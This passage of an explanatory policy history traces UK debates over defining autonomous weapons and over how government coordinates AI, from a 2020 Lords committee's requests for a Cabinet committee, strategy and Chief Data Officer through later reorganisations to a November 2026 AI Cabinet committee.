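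The government refused, and this time gave a different reason. The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) argued that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, which would threaten British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. It added that a ban might also cover systems that could act alone but whose operators never let them. The ministry preferred to assess human control across a weapon's whole life, from design to use, and to vary the level of control with the setting. For example, a ship's defences against fast missiles might need more autonomy than a weapon used in a crowded city.

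Judging control case by case has some merit. The fear of defining autonomous weapons is less convincing, because the United States has a definition and has still resisted a treaty. In the April 2024 debate on the inquiry, Browne pointed out that the NATO wording Britain relied on did not define even "goals" and "parameters" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024)). According to Computer Weekly, the defence minister, the Earl of Minto, maintained that a definition or new international rules would help Britain's adversaries.

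Labour took office that July and kept much of this approach. The ministry's military AI rules of November 2024 require "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. In February 2026 Luke Pollard, a defence minister, said that using AI to help choose targets did not reduce the need for "robust human judgement" (Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026)). The ministry began a review of its safety rules the same month. The review's definition, quoted in techUK's *Call for evidence* (2026), also covers autonomous systems in general, describing them as ones that can "sense, decide, and act" with some independence.

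By June, defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose the targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). The armed forces minister, Al Carns, suggested that exceptional circumstances might justify removing people from targeting decisions, while the government still insisted that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons (Barrientos, in *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention*). Without an official definition of such weapons, Parliament has no agreed way to tell whether a particular weapon would break that assurance.

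The question has become more pressing as Britain buys more of these systems. Its latest defence investment plan sets aside more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030, and in August 2026 Andy Burnham signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) warned in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that rapid investment could undermine security unless the government also required testing and was open about how it used the technology.

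The Foreign Office says it is working through the United Nations and NATO on responsible military AI. Its summary of that work in *Armed Conflict* (UK Parliament, 2026) does not mention a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of one (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). When countries met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiations, opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the outcome. They agreed to keep talking and left open whether any future rules would be legally binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

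## Why did it ask for a Cabinet committee and a five-year strategy?

The remaining four of the 17 numbered items are about who in government was in charge of AI. The Liaison Committee thought nobody senior was coordinating the government's many advisory bodies or making sure public services followed their advice.

### Who was responsible for AI in 2020

Amanda Solloway, the science minister, brought a grid to the hearings in October 2020 showing which part of government did what. She had asked for it after being "not quite sure where everything sat cross-departmentally", according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's transcript. Caroline Dinenage, the digital minister, said the grid "looks quite complicated". The Office for AI, shared by the digital and business departments, was responsible for AI policy, while the Government Digital Service and the Cabinet Office were responsible for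 the government's own use of AI and data.

The government's plans were just as scattered. Lord Clement-Jones asked what its AI priorities were for the next one, three and five years. Solloway listed recent spending and said "There are lots of strategies", pointing to a review of foreign and security policy, a digital strategy, a data strategy, a research road map and an AI strategy from the national research funding agency.

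Some of the advisory bodies had overlapping jobs. Clement-Jones asked where the new Regulatory Horizons Council, which advised on rules for emerging technologies, fitted in. Roger Taylor of the CDEI acknowledged "a very clear overlap" between the two but said they were working together to avoid duplication. Simon McDougall of the ICO described cooperation between the various bodies as "so far, so good".

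The bigger problem was in the public services that were supposed to follow their advice. Taylor told the peers that public organisations did not work to uniform standards and that there was "significant variation in practice" (House of Lords Liaison Committee). Many were still learning how to judge whether a use of data was in the public interest, or how to check that a system did what they had said it would. Carly Kind's complaint that councils lacked support was part of the same problem. Taylor also saw "a real benefit" in national leadership and clear objectives from the centre, the most direct support from any witness in that session for the committee's eventual proposal.

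Baroness Rock asked ministers for specific examples of AI working well in government. Solloway described how the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency looks for garages that commit fraud in MOTs, the annual roadworthiness tests for vehicles. The agency ran a clustering model, which groups garages that behave similarly, on three months of test data. It combined the result with each garage's disciplinary record to produce a risk score for every garage in Great Britain. The agency could then rank garages and individual testers, and look for regional trends. It updated the data every three months, which kept the scores current without daily fluctuations.

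This is a sensible way to decide where to send inspectors, but it needs safeguards. If two garages are equally careless but only one has a disciplinary record, that one gets a higher score and more visits. Inspectors then find more faults there, which raises its next score. Someone has to decide whether the agency must correct for this, and whether a garage can see and challenge its score. Rock had asked about governance as well as examples, and Solloway responded on governance by talking about the grid. Lorna Gratton, co-head of the Office for AI, said later in the session that it "remains to be seen" how well departments would comply with the guidelines on data ethics and on buying AI.

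### The case against a single AI minister

Rock also asked whether the government should have a dedicated minister for AI. Dinenage thought this might make things worse, because other departments could lose interest if one minister was responsible for everything. Dinenage had learned this as a health minister. The Department of Health wrote the first version of a strategy for carers on its own, and overlooked children who were carers and carers who relied on welfare. Dinenage brought in other departments, and seven ministers from seven departments signed the final version. Clement-Jones called this the most sophisticated argument he had heard against an AI minister.

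Dinenage had a point, because the transport department knows far more about garages than an AI minister would, and it is more likely to use AI well if it regards the work as its own. But the carers strategy improved because a minister took charge of coordinating departments, and nobody clearly had that job for AI. Dinenage said that sharing responsibility was a strength as long as "we all get on with each other, which luckily Amanda and I do", but both had left those posts by the time the government published its AI strategy in September 2021.

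Dinenage's argument also works much less well against a Cabinet committee. Each department would keep its own responsibilities, and ministers would settle disagreements together.

### What the committee asked for, and the reply

The requests, which DCMS reprinted in the government response, were these:

- **Paragraph 72:** The government must set up a Cabinet committee. Its terms of reference should include the strategic direction of AI policy, and the use of data and technology by both national and local government.
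- **Paragraph 73:** The committee's first task should be to commission and approve a five-year AI strategy. The strategy should consider whether the existing bodies and their remits were sufficient, and how to help people benefit from AI without being exploited by it.
- **Paragraph 79:** The government must take immediate steps to appoint a Chief Data Officer, who would champion AI in the public service and make sure that staff throughout it understood AI and used public data safely.

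The part about local government would have been the hardest to carry out. A Cabinet committee's decisions bind ministers but not councils, which have their own elected leaders. To influence them, ministers could offer money and guidance or change the law.

DCMS defended the existing arrangement, writing that sharing responsibility across the whole of government would spread the benefits of AI. It gave the health service's digital unit, NHSX, as an example of a body that understood what AI could do in its own field. It neither accepted nor rejected a Cabinet committee. It wrote that the government was "currently considering" a national strategy, which would look at governance, including at Cabinet committee level. The peers wanted senior ministers to take charge before commissioning a strategy, but DCMS suggested that a strategy, if there was one, might consider whether they should take charge.

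DCMS listed three appointments, announced on 12 January 2021, in place of a Chief Data Officer. Paul Willmott would chair a new Central Digital and Data Office, Joanna Davinson would run it, and Tom Read would head the Government Digital Service. The new office gave data a stronger place at the centre of government, but none of the three had the job the committee had described.

### Who deserves credit for the strategy?

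The AI Council published its own advice, the *AI Roadmap*, on 6 January 2021, less than three weeks after the follow-up report. The *AI Roadmap* made 16 recommendations on research, skills, data and the wider use of AI. Like the follow-up report, it called for a national AI strategy and faster work on legal frameworks for sharing data, including data trusts. DCMS quoted the passage on data sharing in the government response.

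The council had not taken the idea from the Lords. Solloway told the peers on 14 October 2020, two months before they reported, that the council had already developed the Roadmap and that the government was awaiting its publication. The peers therefore knew that advice on future AI policy was coming. Wendy Hall, a member of the council, gave evidence to them the same morning.

In March 2021 the digital secretary, Oliver Dowden, promised a national AI strategy. The Lords can claim to have asked for one in public first, but the idea was already circulating among the government's advisers. In its response to the Lords, DCMS discussed a national strategy as a recommendation of the Roadmap. The follow-up report probably added to the pressure, and it gave ministers a formal deadline to respond, but there is little sign that it caused the strategy.

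The distinctive parts of the report's request were a Cabinet committee in charge, a five-year period and a review of the existing bodies, and these are a fairer test of its influence.

### The strategy and its successors

The government published its ten-year National AI Strategy on 22 September 2021. It had three aims: to invest in AI's long-term needs, such as skills, data and computing power; to spread its benefits to every sector and region; and to get its governance right at home and abroad. The second aim partly answered the request to prepare society for AI, but none of the three covered the review of public bodies. The Office for AI, rather than a group of senior ministers, was to oversee delivery.

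In the May 2022 debate Clement-Jones called the objectives "absolutely spot on" but still wanted a way to coordinate policy and enforce compliance "at the highest level" (Hansard). For example, the government had guidelines on how public bodies should buy AI, but the Procurement Bill then before Parliament did not mention them. The government published an action plan for the strategy in July 2022. Four months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ministers began to focus on general-purpose models.

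By the end of February 2024, the government had closed, absorbed or renamed the bodies that the Lords wanted it to review, in effect deciding that the 2020 arrangement was not sufficient. The AI Council closed in 2023. That year the government also set up a taskforce of technical specialists to study the most advanced models. The taskforce grew into what is now the AI Security Institute. In February 2024 the Office for AI became a policy directorate inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the CDEI was renamed.

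The new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology did more than the strategy to simplify how government divided responsibility for AI. Rishi Sunak created the department in February 2023 and gave it the AI work of both the digital and business departments. After the 2024 election, Labour moved the Government Digital Service and the Central Digital and Data Office there from the Cabinet Office. For the first time, one department was responsible for both AI policy and the use of AI across government.

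Labour also produced a new plan, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, when the ten-year strategy was little more than three years old. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it, and the government published it in January 2025 and agreed to take forward all 50 recommendations. The new plan focused much more on infrastructure and included a promise to increase public computing capacity for AI twentyfold by 2030. In its response, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the government cited more than £25 billion of private investment in data centres since July 2024 and promised a long-term strategy for computing power in spring 2025.

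That strategy came out slightly late, in July 2025. The same month, a large public supercomputer for AI, Isambard-AI, opened in Bristol. By the end of the year the government had chosen sites in Oxfordshire, the North East and Wales for AI Growth Zones, where data centres get help with planning permission and electricity connections. These were real results, but more computing power does not help a council decide whether to trust a program that ranks benefit claims.

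Progress inside public services was slower. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, surveyed 87 government bodies in 2023 and found that 37% were using AI, typically for only one or two purposes. About a fifth had their own AI strategy. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that follows up the auditors' work, reported that 28% of central government's computer systems were outdated. It warned that poor data locked in old systems was holding back AI, and that the government had no systematic way to share what departments learned from their trials. Taylor and Kind had described much the same unevenness more than four years earlier.

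### The Chief Data Officer

The government did eventually appoint a chief data officer, as the committee wanted. It had done so before, in March 2015, when it gave the role to Mike Bracken, then head of the Government Digital Service, who left the civil service later that year. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that by February 2026 Aimee Smith was Government Chief Data Officer, based in the science and technology department, and gave evidence to MPs on data security.

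With a data officer, one person can answer questions about data across government. But the committee also wanted that person to make safe practice normal throughout the public service. Much of that depends on having the money to replace outdated systems like those MPs found in 2025, and a data officer does not control that money.

### The Cabinet committees

For most of 2021, people outside government could not easily check whether ministers had set up the Cabinet committee the Lords wanted. According to *Cabinet committees*, an explainer by the think tank Institute for Government, the government published no list of these committees between November 2020 and October 2021, although there were reports of new committees.

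In June 2021 Boris Johnson announced a National Science and Technology Council, a Cabinet committee chaired by the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership* (2023) still includes it. So within a year of the follow-up report, senior ministers had a committee where they could discuss AI, but it also had to cover the rest of science. Labour kept a similar committee until November 2025, then replaced it with one on digital matters and technology.

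| Committee | Published remit |
|---|---|
| The one requested in paragraph 72, December 2020 | Strategic direction of AI policy, and the use of data and technology by national and local government |
| Science and Technology, October 2024 | Science and technology, to drive economic growth and national security |
| Digital and Technology, May 2026 | Digital transformation and technology |
| AI, announced November 2026 | Unlocking the opportunities of AI while managing it safely |

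The Digital and Technology committee came close to matching the first row. Its remit was wide enough to include AI policy and the government's use of data, and the Prime Minister chaired it. But local government was again poorly represented. The Cabinet Office listed 13 members for the science committee in 2024 and only four for its successor in 2026. Neither list included the minister responsible for councils, who could attend by invitation when the agenda required it.

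A seat on a Cabinet committee also brings less influence than it might seem to. The Institute for Government explains that many of these committees reach decisions by letter, and that a Prime Minister can use them for real debate or just to approve what others have already decided. Former ministers from several parties told the institute that they had little regard for them. Ed Vaizey, a former digital minister, found them "tick-boxy". John Healey, a former Treasury minister, recalled very few at which ministers took decisions that hadn't essentially been prepared beforehand. If the Lords expected a Cabinet committee to make departments work together, they were relying on the Prime Minister to care enough to use it.

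Responsibility for AI moved again when Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and broke up the science and technology department. Peers used an urgent question to press the government on funding and strategy for AI and science, as Saran reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, already AI minister under Keir Starmer, now attended Cabinet and worked in both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet*. In August, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the government about the reorganisation. Their *Letter from Chair of SITC re Machinery of government* (2026) went to the Cabinet Office, the digital and culture department and the new business department, much the same three departments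 that shared AI and data on Solloway's grid.

Burnham's arrangement involves more senior people. Dinenage feared that a minister in a single department would leave the others uninterested, but Narayan works across two departments and attends Cabinet. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce and works with Narayan on it, according to the announcement *AI to power change at the heart of government*. But a council that wants to know whose advice to follow may still have to ask several bodies.

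On 30 November 2026, almost six years after the follow-up report, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the Prime Minister. The reasons had changed since 2020, when the Lords were worried about scattered responsibilities and uneven standards in public services. When Burnham announced the committee, he warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The Department for Work and Pensions had also recently suffered a cyberattack that appeared to have used AI.

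The Prime Minister's Office described the committee's purpose only as unlocking AI's opportunities and managing it safely. That is close to the first half of paragraph 72, the strategic direction of AI policy, but it omits the second half, how national and local government use data and technology. The statement mentioned councils only as institutions to be protected. It said the Budget had set aside another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It did not ask the committee to produce a strategy or review the existing bodies. Burnham was the only member it named, so it was not clear whether the minister responsible for councils would have a seat this time.
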